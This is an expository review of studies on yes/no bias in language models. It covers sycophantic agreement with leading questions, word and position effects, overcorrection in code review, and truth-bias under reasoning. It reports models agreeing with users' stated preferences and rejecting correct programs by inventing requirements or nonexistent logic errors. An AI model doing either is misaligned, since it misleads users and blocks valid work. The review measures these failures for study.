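In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) studied how 106 models respond when a user fishes for agreement. The questions were about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take, and each prompt asked for only a yes or no. Parikh asked about both options of every decision so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out. The study also checked answers given as letters, because a preference for the word "yes" should disappear in that format.

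Each question came in three wordings. One asked whether Luna was the better choice, without naming the alternative, and another asked the same thing after naming both options. The third asked, "Should I go with Luna?" Parikh also turned each question into a statement with "right?" or "maybe?" at the end. The average share of yes answers varied widely:

| Wording | Neutral question | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
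|---|---|---|---|
| Better choice, one option named | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Better choice, both options named | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with it? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

A model that always judged exactly one of the two options to be better would say yes half the time in the first two rows. When shown both options, the models often said no to each. When asked whether to go with an option, they often approved both, which is reasonable if either name would do. The yes-rate for the same 20 decisions therefore ranged from 31% to 71% before Parikh added any pressure to agree.

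Adding "maybe?" to the question drew more agreement than adding "right?" from nearly every model in every wording. Compared with the neutral question, "right?" lowered agreement on average, but its effect differed between older and newer models. When the question named one option, "right?" raised agreement by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. In five of the six model families that Parikh traced over time, the effect of "right?" shifted toward less agreement.

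When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models, so the models show no general resistance to users' preferences.

Parikh then repeated the neutral and "right?" versions on 102 models with the letters A and B in place of yes and no. Each letter meant yes half the time. For the models that had agreed more often with "right?", much of the effect disappeared, falling from 32 points to 4 for MythoMax, from 24 to 6 for Phi-4, and from 16 to zero for Qwen-2.5-72B. Part of the apparent sycophancy was a tendency to answer "yes", which "right?" strengthened.

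When the newer models answered with letters instead of "yes" or "no", they still agreed less often with questions that included "right?". This was true of 48 of the 49 models that had clearly shown the effect before, so a bias toward the word "no" can't explain their behavior.

A reply that opens with "no" may not express disagreement. A person read 47 of the longer replies that opened this way and judged 24 of them to be refusals to choose or answers amounting to "it depends". Parikh therefore draws conclusions only about how often models agree. Some of the 106 models also reason before they answer, so the averages include answers given after reasoning as well as label-only answers.

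Using letters as answer labels can introduce another bias. In the moral-dilemma experiments of *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude Opus 5 with thinking off favored one of the letters A and B by 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.01 for the digits 1 and 2. Unless each label stands for yes in half the prompts, as in Parikh's test, a preference for a letter will look like a preference for an answer.

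### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

A model that says yes too often could be responding to the word "yes", to the option the prompt prints first, or to the verdict in favor of whatever the question proposes. In a yes-or-no question, these are usually the same answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang aimed to separate them using 20 dilemmas from earlier research, such as whether to pay a ransom.

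The dilemmas came from a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which reported that language models show stronger biases than people do in moral decisions, including a yes-no bias. To find out what that bias consists of, Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some with several reasoning settings. The figures below are for models with reasoning turned off.

The procedure starts with two prompts, one asking whether the model approves of an action and the other asking whether it opposes the action. Both end by asking for only "yes or no". The apparent bias is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers over both prompts. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was −0.74, a strong lean toward no.

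The next step is to reverse the printed order, so that the prompts ask for "no or yes". A preference for a word stays the same when the order changes, but a preference for a position now favors the other word. The average bias over the two orders therefore gives the effect of the word, and half the difference between them gives the effect of position. For Haiku, the word accounted for −0.40 and position for −0.33. The negative position effect means that the model favored whichever answer the prompt printed last. Together, the two effects imply that the bias with "no or yes" would have been only about −0.07.

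This still doesn't separate the word "yes" from approval, since "yes" always approves of what the question proposes. The last step replaces the words with letters, so that A means yes and B means no in some prompts, and the reverse in others. Two verbs, two meanings for the letters and two printed orders give eight versions of each question.

Huang scores an answer +1 if the chosen letter means yes and −1 if it means no, then averages the scores over the eight versions. Each letter means yes in half of the versions, and the yes option comes first in half of them, so preferences for a letter or a position cancel out. The model's opinion of the action also cancels out, because it leads to yes with one verb and to no with the other. The average therefore measures the model's tendency to answer yes, regardless of what the question asks or how the model has to express its answer.

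| Model, reasoning off | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict, measured with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models' heavy bias toward "no" comes from the word and its position. When they answered with letters, they had almost no tendency to give either verdict. Sonnet 4.5's figures are rougher because fewer than half of its planned comparisons had a full set of readable answers. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias in the ordinary test but strongly favored the verdict "yes" when it answered with letters. If that tendency is equally strong when the answer is a word, a preference for the word "no" must have canceled it.

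Huang concludes that the yes-no bias reported by Cheung, Maier and Lieder is real but combines separate effects. The mix of effects differs from model to model, so no standard correction will work for every model.

The separated effects also depend on how the experimenter reverses the question. Huang repeated the experiment on three models, replacing "oppose" with a question about the opposite course of action, as the 2025 study had done. Luna's tendency toward the verdict "yes" fell from +0.42 to +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a preference for the word "no" appeared, at −0.29. Haiku's apparent bias grew from −0.74 to −0.94. Luna's +0.42 was measured with only one pair of verbs and may not hold for other questions.

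### Why the difficulty of the items matters

The size of a bias also depends on how sure the model is about the items. Huang found that when a model strongly favored one course of action, it answered both versions of the question consistently and showed no visible bias. The bias appeared in dilemmas where the model was close to undecided. A small bias can change the answer in those cases, but it can't change an answer that the model would give almost every time.

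A bias near zero can therefore have more than one explanation. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still showed almost no apparent bias, which is fairly good evidence that these features of the prompt have little effect on it. Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on, also had a bias near zero but was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. In Huang's statistical model, Gemini's result comes from a pull toward the word "no" and an opposing pull toward the first option. In a classification task, bias measured on clear cases may be a poor guide to bias on borderline ones, which are the most likely to change sides when the prompt changes.

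As a further check, Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, without using yes, no or a letter, and had two other models classify the replies. Both classified 97.5% of the 23,035 replies as a clear choice, and they never assigned opposite choices to the same reply. For the median model setting, the resulting positions on the dilemmas correlated at 0.87 with the models' ratings on numerical scales, and equally well with their yes-or-no answers averaged over both verbs and both printed orders. On these dilemmas, averaging yes-or-no answers over the reversed forms gave much the same judgments as leaving out yes and no.

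## Verdict first, explanation second

Asking a model to explain its verdict afterward may change its bias toward yes or no, compared with a label-only prompt. The model gives its verdict before it writes the explanation, so any such change must come from the request for an explanation.

The request may hint at the answer. People tend to write "please fix the code" when they expect something to be wrong with it, and a model trained on such text may treat the phrase as evidence that the code is faulty. The request may also raise the standard, since a reviewer who must point to particular lines might start counting problems of style or efficiency, which the yes-or-no question alone did not cover. Both explanations are conjectures, because the experiments below measured only the models' answers.

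A small experiment on numerical estimates shows that a request can affect a model's answer even when the model answers before carrying it out. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) tested two Claude models on 30 questions, each with a misleading number in the prompt. For example, the prompt asking for Senegal's population said that some sources put it at 54 million, about three times the true figure. When the prompt asked only for an estimate, the misleading numbers shifted the answers toward them by 10.4% on average. The shift was 3.5% when the prompt asked for the estimate first and then for a list of anything in the prompt that could bias it. It was 5.4% when the list came before the estimate, so writing the list first brought no further benefit. These averages are rough, because the misleading number moved the estimate by 15% or more in only 8 of the 60 combinations of question and model.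 The request also mentioned bias, which is itself a strong hint.

### Code review with correct programs only

The best-known evidence comes from code review. In a 2025 study, Jin and Chen gave three models correct programs from HumanEval, MBPP (a set of basic programming problems) and QuixBugs (40 short algorithms), and asked whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked for only a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for both, plus a corrected version of any program the model rejected. The table shows the share of correct programs each model accepted.

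| Model | Benchmark | Verdict only | Plus explanation | Plus fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| | MBPP | 63.7% | 38.2% | 30.9% |
| | QuixBugs | 62.5% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| | MBPP | 66.5% | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| | QuixBugs | 72.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| | MBPP | 56.9% | 66.1% | 55.3% |
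| | QuixBugs | 80.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |

Jin and Chen call the pattern overcorrection, a tendency to assume that correct code has flaws and to propose needless changes. They report that the longest prompt lowered acceptance by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, but only GPT-4o's acceptance fell that much. Gemini's fell by at most 6 points and Claude's by at most 11. The explanation alone raised acceptance in two of the nine rows, most clearly for Claude on MBPP. Gemini's acceptance on QuixBugs was the same with the longest prompt as with the shortest.

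Because every program was correct, the share accepted is both the recall and the yes-rate. Any model that accepts at least one program has 100% precision, since there were no defective programs to accept. The drop could therefore mean that the models became worse at judging code, or that they became stricter with both correct and defective code.

### Adding defective programs

The 2026 study by Jin and Chen can distinguish between these possibilities because it paired each correct program with a defective one and tested five models. The table gives precision, recall and yes-rate on HumanEval, calculated from the published error rates, with correct code as the positive class. Each cell lists the values for the verdict alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a fix.

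| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Yes-rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8 → 100 → 100 | 73.8 → 41.5 → 26.8 | 38.1 → 20.7 → 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7 → 91.3 → 92.3 | 74.4 → 76.8 → 65.9 | 41.5 → 42.1 → 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.8 → 98.2 → 99.1 | 73.8 → 65.9 → 64.0 | 38.1 → 33.5 → 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4 → 66.7 → 72.2 | 42.7 → 13.4 → 15.9 | 29.9 → 10.1 → 11.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 90.5 → 82.5 → 91.3 | 64.0 → 68.9 → 51.2 | 35.4 → 41.8 → 28.0 |

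From the shortest prompt to the longest, recall and the share of yes answers fell in all 15 combinations of the five models and three benchmarks. Precision rose in 11 of them, the exceptions being Llama and Mistral on MBPP and QuixBugs. When yes is the positive class, a model that gains precision and loses recall on the same test set must also be answering yes less often.

With defective code as the positive class, GPT-4o's recall rose from 97.6% to 100% when the prompt asked for an explanation. Its precision fell from 78.8% to 63.1%, and then to 57.7% when the prompt also asked for a fix. With both requests, the model caught the four defective programs it had originally missed, but it wrongly rejected 77 more correct programs.

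Most of this is a change in threshold. With the standard correction for zero counts, GPT-4o's discrimination on HumanEval was 2.55 with the verdict alone and 2.53 with an explanation, while its threshold c for approving code rose from 0.65 to 1.48. With the longest prompt, c rose in all five models, by between 0.2 and 1.0. Discrimination fell clearly in three of them, barely moved in Gemini and rose slightly in Claude. Asking for an explanation and a fix made the models less likely to approve code, but there is little sign that it made them better at telling correct code from incorrect code.

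The explanation alone had a less consistent effect. Compared with the verdict-only prompt, it lowered the yes-rate in eight of the 15 combinations and raised it in seven, though several of the rises were tiny. Mistral's yes-rate rose on all three benchmarks. On HumanEval it went from 35.4% to 41.8%, and with defective code as the positive class, precision rose slightly from 72.2% to 73.3% while recall fell from 93.3% to 85.4%. This pattern of more yes answers, higher precision and lower recall arises here because a no answer flags the code as defective. It also appears for Mistral on MBPP and, very slightly, for Claude on MBPP. Most combinations don't show it, and Mistral's discrimination on HumanEval got worse.

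Results vary enough between runs to make the smaller effects doubtful. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 73.8% in the 2026 study. Even within the 2026 paper, two tables give different results for the longest prompt. Gemini's rate of wrong rejections on HumanEval is 34.1% in one and 25.0% in the other, and the lower figure would leave almost no difference from the verdict-only prompt (25.6%). For Claude, the same two tables give 36.0% and 46.0%. GPT-4o's large shift holds up despite this variation, but shifts of a few points may not.

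### Whether the explanation supports the verdict

An explanation written after the verdict can still reveal something about it. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each verdict agreed with its explanation, without judging the code. Across the three benchmarks, GPT-4o's own explanations contradicted the verdict or were too vague to support it in 24 cases with the explanation prompt and 39 with the fix prompt. For Gemini, the counts were 185 and 128. If the counts cover every program, the rates are about 2% and 3% for GPT-4o and about 13% and 9% for Gemini.

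GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected the code and then described it as correct. Gemini contradicted itself in 147 cases, and in 88% of them it did the opposite, approving the code and then listing defects. Llama and Mistral mostly showed Gemini's pattern, while Claude's contradictions were more evenly split. In these cases, the model might have given the other verdict if it had been free to write the explanation first.

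But they account for only a small part of overcorrection. GPT-4o wrongly rejected more than 1,000 programs under the two longer prompts, and fewer than 60 of those rejections came with an explanation that the code was fine. The model nearly always gave a reason that matched its verdict. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that all five models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In almost half (48.2%), the models claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1% they invented a requirement, in 13.2% they alleged a mistake at a boundary such as the first or last element, and in 11.7% they misread the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare, which is some evidence against the idea that the longer prompts just led the models to apply a wider standard.

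An explanation that agrees with the verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. Even when the models correctly rejected a defective program, their explanations named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, though they described the symptom correctly in 91% to 100%, depending on model and benchmark.

### A replication with newer models

In November 2026, Farrag checked the benchmarks, then repeated the experiment with the original prompts and six current models (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 2026). The benchmarks had serious faults. The MBPP tests define their assertions but never run them, so every program that loads passes. The 533 MBPP pairs come from only 91 different requirements, and one mislabelled program can count against a model several times. Of the 528 distinct "defective" MBPP programs, 277 do not compile, mostly because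 of indentation errors, which the reviewer is prompted to ignore. In HumanEval, 17 of the 164 supposedly correct programs fail stronger tests.

Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed the check, added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, and was left with 424 correct and 612 defective programs. These are the shares of correct programs that the models rejected:

| Model | Verdict only | Plus explanation | Plus fix |
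|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

As in the original, longer prompts led to more rejections of correct programs, this time in every model. When the same model judged the same correct program with the shortest and the longest prompt, its answer changed from yes to no in 158 cases and from no to yes in 22. Asking for an explanation raised the rate of wrong rejections by 3.4 percentage points, and also asking for a fix raised it by another 1.9. The acceptance rate for defective programs fell only slightly, from 1.0% to 0.8%. With correct code as the positive class, recall therefore fell from 89.4% to 84.0% and the yes-rate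 from about 37% to 35%, while precision stayed between 98% and 99%. The newer models already approved almost no defective programs, so rejecting more programs barely improved their precision.

The effect is much smaller in absolute terms than in Jin and Chen's data. On the original items with the original scoring, Farrag's models wrongly rejected 14.9% of correct programs with the verdict-only prompt and 20.3% with the longest prompt, compared with Jin and Chen's averages of 41.9% and 60.7%. The relative increases were closer, at 37% for Farrag and 45% for Jin and Chen.

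Some of the remaining rejections that were counted as wrong were right. Farrag examined all 135 programs that were labeled correct but that at least one model had rejected under the longest prompt. Earlier checks had already found defects in 38 of them, and Farrag found defects in 39 more. In 29 of those 39 cases, a model that rejected the program had identified the actual defect. With corrected labels, the rate rose from 3.7% to 5.9%. This estimate is probably low because the search concentrated on rejected programs, and Farrag treats it as a check on the main result. Still, it suggests that some of the apparent overcorrection is the model finding bugs that the benchmark's creators missed.

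The replication does not cleanly test an immediate verdict, because some of the models probably reasoned before giving the visible yes or no. Five of them ran with their default reasoning settings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at high effort. The request for an explanation could also have shaped any hidden reasoning.

For a developer, the longer reply may be worth the extra wrong rejections. When the models correctly rejected a defective program, 93.1% of the fixes they proposed passed the tests, and two judge models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect. Based on Farrag's corrected labels, a team that submits 100 programs, 10 of them defective, would get about two more wrong rejections and about nine working repairs.

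### One-sided wording

After the verdict, the longest prompt in all these experiments continues, "If your answer was NO, explain why the code does not meet the requirement", and then asks for a fix, also only if the answer was no. It asks for nothing more after a yes. This imbalance may explain the fall in yes answers, in which case asking for an explanation of either answer might not have the same effect.

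The imbalance could also push the model toward yes, since a yes requires much less writing. The results show that any such effect was too weak to prevail. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a richer prompt may signal different review criteria, and that a stronger design would use several wordings of each prompt.

They describe their middle prompt as asking for a brief explanation of why the code meets or does not meet the requirement, which favors neither answer. If the actual wording was that balanced, one-sidedness can't explain why GPT-4o's recall on HumanEval dropped from 73.8% to 41.5% with that prompt. One-sided wording could explain why the yes-rate moved in both directions across models with the middle prompt but in only one direction with the longest, which adds the conditional request for a fix.

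Neither Jin and Chen nor Farrag reversed the question, so their results can't show whether the models became more biased toward the word "no" or more likely to judge the code faulty.

To reduce overcorrection, the 2025 study also tried its two reasoning-first prompts, the checklist of obligations and the point-by-point comparison. These are the shares of correct programs accepted, next to the verdict-only prompt:

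| Model | Benchmark | Verdict only | Obligations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 52.4% | 72.0% | 85.4% |
| | MBPP | 63.7% | 48.3% | 68.9% |
| | QuixBugs | 62.5% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 59.1% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| | MBPP | 66.5% | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| | QuixBugs | 72.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 78.0% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| | MBPP | 56.9% | 66.1% | 62.7% |
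| | QuixBugs | 80.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Acceptance rose in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and all 18 figures are higher than those for the prompt that asked for a fix. Jin and Chen credit the prompts with directing the model toward real differences between the requirement and the code. But the prompts dropped the request for a fix, removed the one-sided condition and put the analysis before the verdict all at once, so the gain can't be assigned to any one of these changes. It is also unclear whether the models' judgement improved, because the test contained only correct programs, and a prompt that made the models approve everything would have scored 100%.

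In the 2026 study, they instead kept the longest prompt and ran the model's proposed fix. A filter changes the verdict from no to yes if the original program passes the tests and the fix either behaves identically or breaks something. Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while wrong approvals rose slightly in most models. Farrag reran the filter on the checked Python programs and found a smaller drop in wrong rejections, from 12.5% to 8.6%. Replacing the benchmark's hidden tests with the examples printed in the requirement made almost no difference, which matters because a reviewer would have only those examples in practice.

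### Requests that favor neither answer

Few experiments have tested a neutrally worded request for an explanation after the verdict, with everything else held constant. The clearest one is in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026), though its answers are cell types instead of yes or no. A 27-billion-parameter model called C2S-Scale read a list of a cell's most active genes and chose the cell's type from a list of options. The model did this for 2,000 cells, with two prompts per cell. The prompts were identical except that one had an extra line, after the line for the cell type, reading "Rationale:" with a note to give the genes that support the choice. Both prompts ended with "Cell type:", so the model wrote the label first.

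The extra line lowered accuracy from 0.45 to 0.41. It changed the predicted cell type for 18.2% of the cells, turning 140 correct answers into wrong ones and 57 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy fell by up to 10 points in four of the five collections of cells and rose from 0.26 to 0.34 in the fifth, the lung collection. The scoring treated four of the lung labels as the same type, which may have contributed to the rise.

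This is good evidence that a request for reasons can change a verdict without any hint that the item is faulty. It is uncertain how far the result applies to yes-or-no questions. C2S-Scale learned to name cell types from gene lists, not to justify its answers, so a line outside its usual format might affect it more than a general-purpose model. Its task also has many possible labels, so the result can't show whether asking for reasons changes how often a model says yes.

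Other neutral requests are harder to interpret because the explanation may come first. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four models sort images into two to four classes. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with the label alone to 90.1% with a required explanation in formal logic. They liken even their simplest explanation prompt to chain of thought, so the text of the explanation may have influenced the label. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to choose between gambles. Requests for a one-sentence or mathematical explanation shifted the choices of conversational models, while four of the seven reasoning models stayed stable under both. A request for mathematics may well lead a model to calculate before it chooses, but the stability of the reasoning models suggests that they depend less on such cues.

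*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) contains a pair of prompts suited to a binary test. Both ask an LLM judge whether an answer meets a criterion and require a true-or-false verdict followed by an explanation field. One requires the field to be left empty, while the other asks for a brief justification and does not suggest that "false" needs more defense than "true". Using such prompts on Jin and Chen's paired programs, with the question asked in both directions, would show how much of the overcorrection comes from asking for reasons and how much from asking for faults.

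## Reasoning first, verdict second

Reasoning before the verdict can supply a step that the model would otherwise skip, as working through [-3, -1] did for the function that should return the largest number in a list. But reasoning can also lead the model to a wrong answer. If the model begins by writing that the function correctly keeps the largest value so far, the next sentences will tend to be consistent with that claim, and the model may approve the program as a result.

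Whether reasoning first favors yes or no depends partly on the question. The correct answer to "Does the code meet the requirement?" is yes only if every part of the code is right, so each additional check gives the model another chance to find a fault, real or imagined. Suppose a model checks four parts of a correct program and wrongly objects to each part 10% of the time. If these errors are independent, it approves the program 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of the time. If the question is "Does the code contain a defect?", the same four checks produce a wrong yes 34.4% of the time. A model that looks for reasons to accept the program would instead err toward yes on the first question and no on the second.

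The model may also lean toward an answer before it starts reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question and tend to reflect for too long when their reasoning contradicts that guess.

### More no answers when the model lacks the facts

The most direct evidence on yes and no comes from Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They put the same factual questions to four models in two formats. In the yes/no format, the model answered with one of those words. In the multiple-choice format, it chose between two options that spelled out what yes and no would mean. For each format they calculated

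Δ = accuracy on true-no items − accuracy on true-yes items

and then combined the two values:

bias score = ½ (Δ in yes/no format − Δ in multiple-choice format)

A model that is skeptical of the claims will have a high Δ in both formats. Subtracting one Δ from the other removes the effect of that skepticism and leaves the extra lean toward no that appears when the model has to say the word. If both kinds of item count equally, the yes-rate is (1 − Δ) / 2.

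To test each model's knowledge, Song and colleagues sorted questions from seven datasets into those it answered correctly, those it got wrong and those for which it had no answer. They let the model reason and allowed it to answer "I don't know". For three datasets, it chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", with the options in three orders, and they kept only the items on which its choice stayed the same. For the other four, it answered an open question and GPT-4o checked the answer.

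With a label-only prompt, the bias was strongest on items the model had no answer for, where the score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. When Song and colleagues asked the models to reason first, the score rose in 10 of 12 combinations of model and item group, and in 11 of 12 if the prompt also supplied a relevant text. The table shows the results without such a text for items the models had no answer for, averaged over the datasets. Each cell gives the label-only value and then the reasoning-first value, and the last column can be derived from the first.

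| Model | Δ, yes/no | Δ, multiple choice | Bias score | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 → 0.54 | −0.15 → −0.22 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 18.1% → 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.26 → −0.03 | 0.28 → 0.41 | 8.5% → 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 → 0.33 | 0.13 → 0.17 | −0.04 → 0.08 | 47.3% → 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 → 0.42 | −0.16 → −0.05 | 0.21 → 0.24 | 36.5% → 29.1% |

On average, the yes-rate on these items fell from 27.6% to 23.9%. But a higher score doesn't always mean more no answers. Qwen's score rose the most even though it said yes slightly more often. Reasoning removed its lean in the multiple-choice format but left most of its lean in the yes/no format. Δ in the yes/no format rose in seven of the 12 combinations and fell in five. The study is therefore better evidence that reasoning widens the gap between the two formats than that it makes models say no.

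The extra no answers didn't come with better overall performance on the items in the table. In the yes/no format, weighted F1, which combines precision and recall over both answers, changed by at most 0.01 in any model. On items GPT-4o knew, however, it rose from 0.86 to 0.91.

One published example suggests that reasoning can produce a wrong no when the model treats a lack of evidence as evidence against the claim. The question was whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. GPT-4o correctly answered yes when it responded directly. When it reasoned first, it named the author, Matt Cohen, wrote that there was no widely available information that he had studied there, and answered no.

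If this is common, models should answer "no" less often when they can answer "I don't know". Song and colleagues' figures support this. When a reasoning-first prompt also allowed the answer "Unanswerable", Δ in the yes/no format fell in all four models on the items they had no answer to, for example from 0.42 to 0.13 in GPT-4o and from 0.79 to −0.05 in Qwen.

The sorting method may have exaggerated the effect of reasoning on the items the models knew. For three datasets, an item counted as known if the model picked the right statement from a list while reasoning. This almost guarantees high accuracy in the multiple-choice format with reasoning, which pushes that Δ toward zero. This problem doesn't affect the items in the table.

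### Attention to the word "No"

To look for a mechanism, Song and colleagues measured attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The instruction in the prompt contained both "Yes" and "No". At each position, and for each of the model's attention heads, they calculated

(attention to "Yes" + attention to "No") × log (attention to "No" / attention to "Yes")

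which is positive when the model attends more to "No". They summed this over all heads and averaged it over the tokens up to the verdict, including the reasoning. GPT-4o's internal values are not public, so the analysis covers the other three models.

On the items the models knew, asking for reasoning lowered the attention score from 5.88 to 4.65 in Llama, from 0.69 to 0.61 in Qwen and from 1.95 to 0.96 in Mistral. Supplying a relevant text lowered it much further, to 1.56 in Llama. Song and colleagues consider this consistent with their main result, since the supplied text reduced the bias and reasoning did not. But compared with the label-only prompt, reasoning lowered the attention score and raised the bias score in all three models. Mistral moved furthest toward "no", even though its attention score halved.

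The averaging may explain this result. A token in the middle of a sentence about Matt Cohen probably attends little to the words "Yes" and "No" in the instruction, so a long stretch of reasoning lowers the average score regardless of the attention just before the verdict. Attention at the last position before the answer would be more informative, but it would still only show a correlation. Showing that attention to "No" causes the bias would require changing that attention and observing the effect on the answers.

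### Believing and disputing claims

Other experiments test whether reasoning changes how readily a model accepts what someone has written. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, studied truth-bias, the tendency to take statements as true whether or not they are. They showed eight models 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half deceptive, and asked whether the writer was telling the truth. The share of reviews judged truthful, which corresponds to the yes-rate here, averaged 59.3% for three reasoning models and 71.0% for three non-reasoning models from the same companies.

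The pairs did not all follow the average. OpenAI's o3 judged 54.5% of the reviews truthful, compared with 90.8% for GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged fewer reviews truthful than Claude 3.5 Haiku did, at 44.8% compared with 66.8%. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 judged more reviews truthful than V3 did, at 78.7% compared with 55.3%. The models in each pair differ in training, and some in size, so the differences in their results can't be attributed to reasoning, and Barkett and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation. R1 and V3 are the most closely matched pair, since DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, and their result was the opposite of the average.

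Their results can be converted into precision and recall for catching deceptive reviews. Each cell gives the figure for V3 and then for R1.

| Prompt | Judged truthful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 60.0% → 92.5% | 55.0% → 66.7% | 44% → 10% |
| Mentions possible deception | 53.5% → 69.0% | 50.5% → 67.7% | 47% → 42% |
| States that half are deceptive | 52.5% → 74.5% | 52.6% → 62.7% | 50% → 32% |

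If "truthful" counts as yes, R1 gave more yes answers than V3 under all three prompts. It therefore flagged fewer reviews as deceptive, with higher precision and lower recall. R1 was also somewhat better at telling truthful reviews from deceptive ones, with a d′ of 0.36, 0.64 and 0.41 in the three rows, compared with 0.21, 0.03 and 0.13 for V3. Both models were poor at the task, however, and R1's precision in the first row rests on only 15 flagged reviews. The OpenAI pair showed the reverse pattern. Under the neutral prompt, o3 caught 59% of the deceptive reviews with about 70% precision, while GPT-4.1 caught 10% with about 91% precision.

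Reasoning models can also accept nearly everything. *All Accept No Reject* (2026) tested six OpenAI models as peer reviewers on 137 manuscripts. o3 and GPT-5 accepted manuscripts at close to the human rate of about 67%, but the other four models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, accepted more than 98%.

Something similar occurs in mathematics. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (ICLR 2026) introduced a set of problems that contradict themselves, so the right response is to object. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting accepted the false premise in 36% of cases, or 70% excluding problems that were too hard for it. Further training on human preferences made such failures more common. The paper reports a comparison between training methods but not between levels of reasoning, so the result shows only that plenty of reasoning doesn't prevent the problem.

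Comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning are more informative. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into user requests, ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. The models replied in free text, and a judge model classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral. The table compares replies with little or no reasoning to replies with reasoning.

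| Model | True claims affirmed | False claims disputed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2% → 75.1% | 45.1% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.8% → 69.8% | 54.7% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% → 77.3% | 59.7% → 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3% → 74.1% | 63.3% → 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% → 82.8% | 71.6% → 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% → 86.2% | 68.6% → 73.7% |

All six models disputed more false claims when they reasoned. Four of them also affirmed fewer true claims, though the drop in GPT-5 Mini was only 0.2 points. The other two, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, affirmed more true claims as well, which was possible because models that reasoned gave fewer neutral replies. In five of the six models, the share of false claims disputed changed more than the share of true claims affirmed.

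Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim, to see how the reasoning went wrong. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty, and in most of those it then made small factual errors while gathering support and built later steps on those errors. In 43% of the replies, the model left out contrary evidence, picked only supporting facts or misrepresented them. Because all 240 replies were failures, these percentages don't show how often reasoning becomes one-sided in general.

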